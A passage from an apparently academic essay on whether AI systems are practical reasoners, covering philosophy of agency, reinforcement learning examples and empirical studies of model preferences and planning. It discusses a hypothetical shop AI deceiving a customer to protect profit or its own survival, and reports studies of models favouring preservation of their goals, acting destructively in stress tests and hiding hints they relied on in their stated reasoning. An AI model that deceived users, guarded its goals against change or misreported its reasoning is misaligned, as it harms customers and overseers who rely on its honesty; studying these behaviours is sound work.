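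This is strong evidence that a system can pick out what is relevant in a written passage without being alive or caring about anything. It is weaker evidence of competence in the world, because whoever wrote the passage had already left out most of what was irrelevant. Long tasks also leave more room for error. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a machine that follows a cake recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of 50 steps has an independent 0.98 chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A good cook also makes mistakes, but notices an eggshell in the mixture and removes it. Experiments are needed to find out how well current agents recover from mistakes in unfamiliar environments and in real shops.

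Jaeger and colleagues think they can show in advance that algorithms will fall short. They argue that an algorithm works inside a small world by definition, because a programmer has fixed its symbols and operations. They add that if another formal search were used to find the relevant features of a large world, that search would need limits, finding those limits would require a further search, and so on without end. They compare this result with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproven.

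The conclusion does not follow. Engineers can specify every operation in a neural network without listing the situations in which its output will be sensible, just as a complete account of a brain's chemistry would not list what its owner understands. The regress is a problem for a system that must justify each limit before it starts, but a trained network, like the woman with the pan, can respond without doing that. Incomplete systems of arithmetic can still prove a great deal. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the process and deny only that they can capture all of it. Experiments should reveal any failure of the mimicry that matters. If there is none, a system can have world-competence, as defined by how well it acts, without being alive, and the disagreement is about whether such a system is an agent.

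### Whether stakes have to be biological

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), distinguishes theories of agency based on internal organisation from those based on behaviour. Theories based on behaviour tend to count too many things as agents, since people readily see intentions even in moving triangles. Theories based on organisation risk chauvinism, because they start from familiar agents and treat those agents' structure as essential. Wong thinks we would need reasons to exclude other structures in advance, and that a good account of agency has to consider both organisation and behaviour.

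This criticism applies to the enactivists' fourth premise, because they have not shown that life is the only way for things to matter to a system. Wong suggests that reinforcement learning appears to give a system goals of its own in some sense, because the system learns to produce outputs according to the reward they bring. An enactivist will answer that engineers chose the reward. Wong compares human feedback in training with the teaching of children and animals, whose goals can be their own even though someone taught them. The comparison is fair about where goals come from, but teaching a child also builds on the hunger, fear and affection the child already has.

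A functional account of stakes would describe what mattering does. When something matters to a person, it directs her attention, interrupts what she is doing, makes her learn from failure and continues to influence her across many situations. A machine could have states that do all of this without producing its own parts. Whether anything would then matter *to* the machine, or would only function as if it did, may depend on whether the machine can feel. Jaeger and colleagues instead trace true motivation to fragility and mortality, but they do not explain why states with the same effects could not motivate a durable machine.

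Self-maintenance also does not make an agent competent. The dung beetle is good at keeping itself alive, yet it goes through the motions of plugging its nest with a ball of dung it no longer has. People with a great deal to lose sell their houses to invest in frauds. Enactivists can accept such cases, because they claim only that self-maintenance is necessary for agency, not that it guarantees good reasoning. But then self-maintenance is at most a precondition, and something else must explain why one organism is wise and another foolish.

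### The verdict on the shop system

On this view, the shop system has solved a problem that people had already reduced to a small world. Its table leaves out some options, such as paying the refund in two instalments, and some circumstances, such as the customer being in hospital. The system calculates perfectly within the table but cannot discover that the table is the wrong one. Barandiaran and Almendros would add that its false promise is an operation rather than an action. An operation is a sequence of events leading to a result that someone else can interpret as a goal, and the system does not care whether it reaches that result.

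Giving the system something to lose would not make it honest. Suppose the shop has 15 dollars, and the system shuts down for good if it cannot cover a cost. Paying the refund would certainly shut it down. Refusing would shut it down if the customer disputed the charge, which has a probability of 0.3, and the false promise would shut it down if she discovered the deceit, which has a probability of 0.2. A system that cared only about its own survival would therefore choose the false promise too. Haugeland and Smith would not count this as the kind of caring they meant, since a good shopkeeper cares what happens to the customer.

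## The view that practical rationality comes in degrees

Kantians say the shop system lacks commitment to an end, Aristotelians that it lacks practical wisdom, and enactivists that it has nothing at stake. Several philosophers who write about AI doubt that any single feature separates practical reasoners from everything else. They think practical rationality consists of several abilities, most of which come in degrees, and that some AI systems already have a few of them. On this view, practical rationality is like knowledge of a language. Someone may follow French films easily but be unable to write a letter in French, and it would be odd to insist that she either knows French or does not.

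Much of this work starts from Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense in light of them. A woman playing against a chess program cannot predict its moves from its circuits, but she may do well by supposing that it wants her queen and has noticed that the queen is undefended. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict in this way, over a wide range of behaviour, is an intentional system. The stance is useless for a table, barely useful for a thermostat and very useful for a chess program, so it suits the view that practical rationality comes in degrees. Its weakness is that it seems to make agency depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, therefore treats successful prediction as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it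 one.

### What makes a learning system an agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action when learning has connected it to an internal state because that state indicates something about the environment. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets and finds that they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when it sees red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking. According to Dretske, the pecking is then an action, governed by something like a thought.

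Butlin objects that this theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training procedure compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. AlexNet developed internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda", so it meets Dretske's conditions. But it does not seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, as a heart does without being an agent.

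In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training would ignore such an effect if there were one. A reinforcement learning system's actions, by contrast, change the situations it will face, and it learns to exploit this.

Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used a method called Q-learning. For each action a in each situation s, the system has a value Q(s, a), its current estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each step it corrects this value in proportion to the error

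R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount rate, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation s′.

Suppose a game begins at a fork. The path to the right has a coin worth 2 points, after which the round ends. The path to the left is empty but leads to a room with a chest worth 10. All the values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half of each error. On its first trip to the left, it gets nothing for the walk and 10 points from the chest, so the value of opening the chest rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for going left is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so the value of going left rises to 2.25. This is already more than the coin's 2 points, and with more trips it approaches 9. The system now ranks the left path higher because it leads to the chest, even though walking it earns no points.

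Butlin concludes that systems like DQN are minimal agents and image classifiers are not. This distinction is useful, but a minimal agent need not make plans, think about its motives or represent why an action is worth taking.

### When a reward loses its value

A system that relies on stored values can go on seeking something it has already learned is worthless. Suppose the Q-learning system has made many trips, and its value for going left is 9 and for going right is 2. The designers then empty the chest and repeatedly place the system directly in the chest room until it learns that opening the chest is worth nothing. When they return it to the fork, it still goes left, because its value for going left stays at 9 until it takes that path again.

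The error on this trip is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, and correcting half of it lowers the value to 4.5. The next two trips lower it to 2.25 and then to about 1.1, so the system walks to the empty chest three times before it turns right.

A model-based system instead represents where each path leads and what it will find there, and it searches ahead through this model before it acts. On its first trip after learning that the chest is empty, it calculates 0.9 × 0 for going left and 2 for going right, so it turns right.

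Psychologists developed this kind of test, called outcome devaluation, for animals. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then gave them an aversion to the pellets while they were away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. The lever no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not have learned to press less by eating new ones. Psychologists call behaviour that adjusts in this way goal-directed and contrast it with habit. A man who has moved house but drives to his old address after work is acting from habit.

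The test is limited as evidence about AI systems because a system could pass it without searching ahead. DQN, for example, keeps a record of past moves and trains on them repeatedly. A system that did this between trips might lower the value it assigns to going left before it returned to the fork. Researchers should therefore examine the algorithm itself when they can.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. As Dung summarises the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, such systems represent facts that favour their actions, given their goals, and act on the basis of those facts. In the game, the fact that the left-hand path leads to a full chest favours going left. The model-based system represents this fact and goes left because of it. The Q-learning system has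 only a number for going left and doesn't represent why going left is good.

Dung thinks this establishes goal-directed control but not action for reasons. When a woman reaches for a glass, parts of her brain predict where her hand will go and select a movement accordingly. She is unaware of these calculations and cannot reflect on them, so they do not seem to be her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for its own reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others. Its informational states count as beliefs only if they combine flexibly with one another and with different goals, and change in response to evidence.

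The glass example is not decisive, because the woman's movement predictions belong to a part of her, and she has her own reason for reaching, which is that she is thirsty. A game-playing program's search is not part of a larger agent. Requiring reflection would also exclude a two-year-old who drags a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits, although she seems to act for a reason. Dung can avoid excluding her, because he offers his conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. But he is right that the model-based system lacks something. It acts on a fact that favours going left, given its goal, but nothing in its search amounts to taking the chest to be worth having.

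### Profiles of agency

Dung treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency. The most basic is goal-directedness, which ranges from seeking or avoiding certain states, as bacteria do, to choosing actions by the value of their outcomes. Autonomy is the ability to act unprompted and to rely more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning involves making decisions that depend on one another over time, but Dung counts this as planning only if the system has learned that one step is useful for another.

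On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has less efficacy than a cat but is far better at planning and reasoning.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities:

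1. representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
2. having goals
3. assigning expected values to actions
4. choosing between them
5. planning and monitoring one's progress
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this without outside control

On this view, it matters how these capacities work together. When an agent acts on an expectation, for example, it also tests whether the expectation is right. Even a robotic vacuum cleaner has several of these capacities to a low degree, while a speck of dust blown along a similar path has none.

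Chai and Railton also observe that, for now, people mostly set the end goals of AI systems. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and an engineer gives a coding agent its task, while the system works out subgoals and plans. People and other animals also change their end goals, which lets them adapt when circumstances change. Chai and Railton do not think that an agent must choose its own end goals. Kantians and Aristotelians, for whom reasoning about ends is central, would say that people still do the most important part of the reasoning for these systems.

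Neither list includes how well a system's goals fit together. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary of a longer paper, Shea (2026) proposes unity of purpose as a further dimension. In his example, a man at a buffet wants food but also wants his friends to think well of him, so he does not gorge himself. He needs to balance these goals in a fairly stable way. If he sacrificed his reputation for a second plate and a moment later gave up his dinner to repair his reputation, he might achieve neither goal, however well he calculated at each moment.

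Definitions of agency based on patterns of behaviour already require some coherence, because we cannot predict what a system will do from its goals if they lead it to act randomly. Definitions based on internal representations do not, because a system could represent many goals and act on a different one each time. Shea thinks these definitions should therefore add a coherence requirement, and that it becomes more important as systems become more sophisticated and have more goals that can conflict.

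Comparing AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with a coding agent built on a language model shows what such profiles add. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes how engineers build language-model agents by placing the model inside a larger program, which lets it plan over long periods. In the simulated town of Smallville, for example, the characters observe events, reflect on them and make plans. A coding agent works with files and software tools rather than other characters. The placements below are rough.

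| Dimension | AlphaZero playing chess | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High: it searches ahead for winning positions | Fairly high, though how it compares outcomes is unclear |
| Autonomy | Learned its strategy without human games, but plays only when someone starts a game | Works through many steps unaided, but on a task someone gives it |
| Efficacy | Very low: it affects only the game | High on a computer: it changes files and runs programs |
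| Planning | Many moves ahead, within one game | Varied tasks, with plans it can revise |
| Acting for reasons | Acts on facts that favour a move, but cannot reflect on them | Can state and criticise reasons, but these may not guide its actions |
| Unity of purpose | Complete within the game: only the result counts | Uncertain, especially over long tasks |
| Source of the end goal | The rules of chess and its designers | Mostly the user's instruction |

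Neither system ranks higher overall, because the coding agent can do much more but AlphaZero's purpose is more unified. In their position paper *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) warn against assuming that agents built on language models can sustain coherent goals. They think adding memory and tools does not fix the faults these agents inherit from the underlying models, such as making things up.

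A system can have unity of purpose without having a good purpose. The shop system's purpose is completely unified because profit is its only goal. It also has goal-directed control, since it calculates the value of each option from its possible results. But it considers one customer at a time and cannot reflect on what it is doing. A graded theorist would say that it does part of what practical reasoning involves. If it had also learned from experience how customers respond, Butlin could say that it makes the false promise for the reason that doing so is likely to bring the customer back.

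### Responding to reasons and owning a commitment

Three recent papers disagree about whether abilities like these could amount to free choice or responsibility. List proposes that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and goals. Suppose a driverless car brakes because it has detected a cyclist. On this view, the car's representation of the cyclist controls the braking if the car would not have braked without that representation, and would still have braked with it in similar circumstances, such as slightly heavier rain.

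The car's software may be deterministic, so it is less obvious that the car could have done anything else. List answers that when we explain an action by an agent's goals, we already assume the agent had options, since we are explaining why the car braked rather than swerved. He adds that a complete description of the algorithm would not make this explanation false, just as a complete description of someone's brain would not make it false that she voted to lower taxes. This does not prove that either of them could have done otherwise in the sense a sceptic about free will has in mind, but anyone who accepts such explanations for people and rejects them for machines only because machines have mechanisms has to justify the difference. List leaves open whether any current system meets all three conditions, and allows that free will may come in degrees.

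*Against Coercion* is more willing to judge current models. It uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one alternative situation, it can recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. The paper argues that language models probably meet this condition when they have to be helpful, honest and harmless at once. These aims often conflict, so a model has to judge how much weight each deserves in a given case.

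The weak definition asks little, since an agent need only respond to a sufficient reason in one alternative situation. A payment agent that would stop a transfer if the bank reported fraud on a Tuesday, but not on any other day, would qualify, yet it does not seem to understand what is wrong with fraud. Fischer and Ravizza required more for moral responsibility, including an intelligible pattern in the reasons an agent recognises. Unlike the payment agent, language models usually handle similar cases in similar ways, so the case for calling them reasons-responsive is stronger than the weak definition requires.

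The paper also asks why a system that can respond to a user's reasons could not respond to its own. But tracking someone's reasons is different from sharing them. An interpreter at a trade negotiation has to understand why her client wants a lower tariff, but she can do her job well without caring about tariffs. She has her own reasons for doing the job, and whether a language model has anything similar is the point in dispute.

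In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not agents in the sense responsibility requires. He holds that a responsible agent must have commitments, be able to regard its actions as its own, and have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and that language models meet none of these conditions.

The title refers to the randomness in how a language model produces text. Keshet is right that this randomness is not choice, because chance does not make anyone the author of an answer. But his opponents do not rely on chance, and List explicitly denies that free will requires unpredictability.

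Keshet's argument about meaning is more ambitious. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a freezing room is faulty, but it is not mistaken in the way a person is who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard. People give the thermometer's reading its meaning, and Keshet thinks the same is true of what a language model writes. A functionalist would reply that a state is a belief because of its causal role within a system. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough to give a system's states meaning for the system itself. That may be true, but most functionalists also require the right internal organisation between them, so his answer does not meet the stronger form of their view. He also describes models as learning only to predict human text, which leaves out their further training with rewards on answers they generate themselves.

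His best example concerns promises. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but someone who notices usually feels some pressure to take one statement back. Weak reasons-responsiveness does not require this pressure, since a system could respond sensibly to reasons in each conversation and carry nothing over to the next.

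Someone who thinks practical rationality comes in degrees can treat commitment as another dimension of it. Systems might differ in how long they keep to a decision and in whether they give it up for good reasons or on a whim. Keshet would insist that a system must also own the decision. But his subject is moral responsibility, which may require more than practical reasoning does. For example, a four-year-old can work out how to reach a high shelf, though nobody holds her fully responsible for what she does.

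### Whether a predicted reward is a reason

In Butlin's argument, facts count in favour of an action given the system's goals. Many philosophers think that normative reasons do not depend on the agent's goals in this way. For a system that maximises points, a full chest favours going left, but whether anything favours collecting points is a separate question.

A Humean may think no further question remains, because if reasons depend on what an agent cares about, and a system can care about points, then the full chest gives the system a reason. Raz would disagree, since he ties reasons to what is worthwhile and not to people's ends. So people who agree about everything the model-based system does can still disagree about whether it responds to reasons.

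Sripada argues for the non-Humean side in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. He imagines an agent that receives 10 points for cheese and none for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but otherwise it will choose cheese. It can learn better ways to get cheese, but it cannot learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function sets the standard for everything it learns. Adding a higher-level reward that chose among lower-level ones would not solve the problem, because the same limit would apply to the higher-level reward.

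Sripada argues that experience cannot correct a bad reward function the way evidence corrects a bad initial belief. Evidence changes a person's beliefs, but not the standard of accuracy that makes some beliefs better than others, and the reward function corresponds to that standard. He adds that an agent rewarded for doing whatever serves its selfish interests might reason its way to the principle that deceiving people for selfish ends is wrong, but the principle would not motivate it. He concludes that reinforcement learners cannot be truly responsible for what they do.

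This may show less about practical reasoning than it seems to. Sripada takes seriously the possibility that people are reinforcement learners too, and accepts that they would then not be truly responsible either. But they would still reason about what to do. An agent with a fixed source of reward can even acquire new ends. In one of Sripada's examples, someone becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, a football team, through innate responses to displays of athleticism and to the company of his father and friends.

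Language models also do not fit the argument neatly, because reward shapes them in training but need not guide them when they act. Researchers can test what a model has learned to respond to. Suppose engineers reward a shop's AI agent for paying what the shop owes customers, and every customer who is owed money happens to complain. The agent could earn this reward by paying debts or by paying anyone who complains. To find out which policy it learned, researchers could give it one customer who complains although the shop owes him nothing, and another who has not noticed that the shop owes her 20 dollars.

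If the agent pays only the customer with the unpaid debt, and does the same in many similar cases, it is responding to the debt. If debts are normative reasons, the agent is then responding to a normative reason, even though it learned to do so through reward. The test does not show whether the agent sees the debt as a reason to pay or has only learned to pay when there is one.

### Degree or kind

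A Kantian could accept every entry in the table and still deny that any of them shows practical reasoning. If practical reasoning begins when an agent holds itself to an end, then a system that has never done this has not reasoned practically even in part, however closely it resembles an agent that has.

Dung's defence of his profile does not answer this objection. He defends the five dimensions mainly as useful for comparing people, animals and AI systems, and stays neutral on whether they capture the real nature of agency. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) makes the related complaint that agentic profiles distinguish systems by how far they have various capacities but do not settle what type of agency, such as moral or legal, they have.

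The fact that children become practical reasoners gradually also doesn't show that practical rationality comes in degrees, because gradual change can produce a difference in kind, as when water warms until it boils. A better reply is to break the Kantian's requirement into separate abilities, including correcting one's own departures from an end and asking whether the end is worth keeping. A coding agent that repairs its program after a failed test has something like the first ability, but it may be unable to ask whether anyone should write the program at all.

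The Kantian can reply that such abilities are not the same when they occur separately as when they occur together. Matthew Boyle defends a view of this kind in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016), arguing that being rational changes what it is to perceive and desire, so reason is not an extra layer on top of perceptions and desires that people share with other animals. A hungry woman can ask whether to eat now, and her hunger is part of a life in which she asks such questions. On this view, a profile is misleading if it treats goal-directedness in a bacterium, a chess program and a person as different amounts of one thing.

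This is the hardest objection for a graded view, and the evidence from language models does not clearly favour either side. Every animal that can plan rationally can also initiate action. *Against Coercion* argues that this connection is an accident of evolution, because language models can analyse a problem in depth but usually wait for a prompt. Someone who agrees with Boyle could reply that a system that never acts on its own analysis is not yet reasoning about what to do.

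A graded theorist could accept that there are differences in kind but hold that there is more than one. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* argues that agents can act for reasons in many ways, which differ in how the agents relate to their reasons. In the case philosophers usually discuss, agents take the reasons to be their own. A chess program that searches ahead might act for reasons in some other way. Searching further would improve its play without making its reasons any more its own.

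## Evidence on whether AI systems have stable ends and can reason about them

A chess program's end is to win, but a language model's end, if it has one, is harder to identify. Prediction, reward and the user's instruction are all candidates. Researchers have therefore looked at what models choose, whether they use their abilities to pursue a goal, what happens inside them before they answer, and how they weigh considerations. In most of these experiments a "preference" is only a tendency to choose one option over another. Such a tendency is better evidence of an end if it holds across situations and affects what the model does.

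### Whether models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers used 500 outcomes, varied the order of the options, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their method, μ(x) is the average utility of outcome x, and σ²(x) measures how much that utility varies from one occasion to another. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

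Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a number into a probability. If x averages one unit more than y, and each variance is 0.5, that number is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular. The researchers also tested whether models valued situations as means to ends. They described situations that made a good or bad outcome more likely, and larger models valued these situations more consistently with the outcomes they led to. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed,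 as Bostrom's argument about preserving goals would predict. But the models were only stating preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that the models actively resist change.

The main criticism is that a forced choice can create the preference it seems to reveal. According to *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when it could answer "neutral", and ranked them only when it had to choose.

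Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about press freedom, for example, might run from a country where journalists risk prison to one where they can publish anything about the government. If a model prefers one version to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer every better version to that outcome. They compared 100 ladders with 30 unrelated outcomes and counted how often the model's preference for the versions never weakened as they became more desirable.

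Across 16 model configurations, this happened in 59.5 per cent of cases on average. The models identified the better of two versions on the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time, so they had not simply misunderstood the ladders. Writing out its reasoning first raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent. Size helped less reliably, since the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3 per cent with reasoning.

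A model fails a whole ladder on this test if its preference dips even slightly once, but it passes if it ignores the differences between versions, because its preference then never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 per cent, but its preferences changed notably little from the bottom of the ladders to the top. It had also written the ladders, though people and another model checked them.

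Chang's idea of parity could excuse some of the failures, since a reasonable agent need not choose the same way twice between outcomes that are on a par. Ajayi and colleagues observe that models usually gave the same verdict in nearly all 20 trials of a comparison. This is weak evidence of a firm preference, because they ran the trials at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so the trials would mostly have agreed anyway.

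*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices that they then had to act on, such as whether to convert 20 temperatures to Celsius or 40. More capable models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. No training objective obviously explains the dislike of tedium, since developers want models to do tedious work, but the researchers had no untrained versions of the models to help them trace its origin.

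In this study, circular preferences became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 for choices between questions. When models that strongly favoured options because of their position in the list were excluded, the correlation was still −0.60 for questions, but for professional tasks it shrank to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. The disagreement with Ajayi and colleagues about capability is therefore smaller than it looks. More capable models seem to have more consistent preferences within a fixed set of options, but they may not extend those preferences consistently to new ones.

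Even a consistent ranking may reflect the task more than the model. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model would trade money for a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing the school essay, but it did so for none of them when writing the news article.

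These differences were much larger than those from rewording the question. But a model drafting a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say, as a novelist does for her characters. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found circular choices in seven open-weight models, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. In one moral dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking plus random noise could not explain the pattern of such choices, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better.

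The researchers suggest that the rankings reflect the different values of the people who wrote the training text. But describing the answers of one model, OLMo 3 7B, about which American cities have more people took the equivalent of almost five rankings. Different values cannot explain the variation in those answers, so some models that appear to have several rankings may just be answering unreliably.

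An agent's ends should also affect how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured seven models' preferences among outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred that work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had room to improve.

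The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or they may have worked like a conscientious translator, who does her best even for a charity she likes less. But they did worse work for harmful causes, so they did not ignore the consequences entirely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for, and found another gap. The answers and choices differed most consistently on how much money the model itself would receive.

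This evidence matters most to instrumentalists and to those who think practical rationality comes in degrees. An instrumentalist has to know what a system wants before judging whether it has chosen good means, and Shea's unity of purpose requires goals that fit together. The evidence supports attributing some broad preferences to models, but not a detailed utility function that guides everything they do. Even a perfectly coherent utility function need not change a Kantian's verdict, because it would be grounds for attributing ends to the system but would not show that the system takes them to be worth pursuing. The evidence also does not address the enactivists' question of whether anything is at stake for the system.

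### Whether models use their ability to pursue a goal

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the second kind of failure. A simple version of the idea is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score)

One study measured goal-directedness by comparing how well a model does on a task with how well its abilities would allow it to do. Suppose a model has to measure some blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Separate tests show that it measures and stacks well enough to reach 90 centimetres, while choosing blocks at random would give 50. If it builds a tower of 70 centimetres, it has gained 20 of the 40 centimetres possible over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. The study used four main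 tasks to compare models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

It is hard to estimate what a model's abilities allow it to do. A person who measures blocks well and stacks them well may still lose track when she has to do both. Her low score could mean that she can't combine the skills, rather than that she is unwilling to use them, and a model's low score could likewise reflect a missing ability to combine skills.

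Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied simpler decisions, including noughts and crosses and games where a player must find which of several options gives the highest reward. A sensible player tries the options often enough to compare them. Language models tended to settle too early on the option with the best rewards so far, or to repeat an action because it had occurred often. They also showed a knowing-doing gap, in which a model might work out in writing that it should try the third option and then choose the first. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap. This suggests that the gap is not a fixed feature of language models, although results from such small games may not apply to agents doing long and varied work.

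A similar gap appears between the values models state and the actions they choose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the two. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of its results, the models agreed almost perfectly about values, but their behaviour often diverged from what they had said. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. In simulated companies, models that had done well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted. Stress tests like these are designed to find failures, so they are better evidence that failures can happen than of how often they do.

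Agents can also stray from their goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well when it had to reach an instrumental goal first, but irrelevant features resembling a goal could affect its behaviour. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from it, they often continued to drift.

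On Bratman's account, someone who has settled on a goal treats an earlier departure from it as something to correct. The trading agents did not reliably do this, which is evidence against attributing a firm commitment to them. However, they may have taken the record as a sign of what their employer now wanted. Researchers could test this by stating in the record that the earlier trades were mistakes.

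The knowing-doing gap also bears on Korsgaard's argument, which requires that an agent be able to fail to meet a standard it accepts. A model that writes that the third option is best and then chooses the first resembles the man who stands outside the dentist's office and cannot make himself go in. But the man's shame suggests that he still holds himself to his decision, whereas the model's statement and choice may come from separate processes that do not correct each other. The model would resemble him more closely if it noticed the mismatch and changed its choice rather than its stated judgment.

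For an instrumentalist, the gap is clearly a fault in taking means to ends. An Aristotelian learns less from these results, because a swindler or an agent that exploits the scoring of its task can also be completely goal-directed.

### Whether models plan ahead and report their reasons accurately

Williams compared the state that represents a coming rhyme in Claude with a human intention. More recent studies have looked for such states in other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. An internal state must cause the model to produce a particular later word or idea, and it must also shape what comes before. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. When completing rhyming couplets, the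 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyme from a model's internal activity. Information about the rhyme was concentrated around the end of the first line. In the Gemma 3 models, one measure of this information rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this result is weaker evidence than one that meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it studied. It also found that the mechanisms for rhyming and answering questions are similar in overall structure but differ in detail.

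This is good evidence that models plan beyond the next word. It supports Bratman's claim that intentions guide the steps leading up to an action. But the model plans a rhyme only a few words ahead, while the woman in Madrid decides on Monday to take a train on Thursday. To plan that far ahead, a language model relies mostly on plans it writes down, so it matters whether its written reasoning guides its actions.

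In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and added a hint to each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

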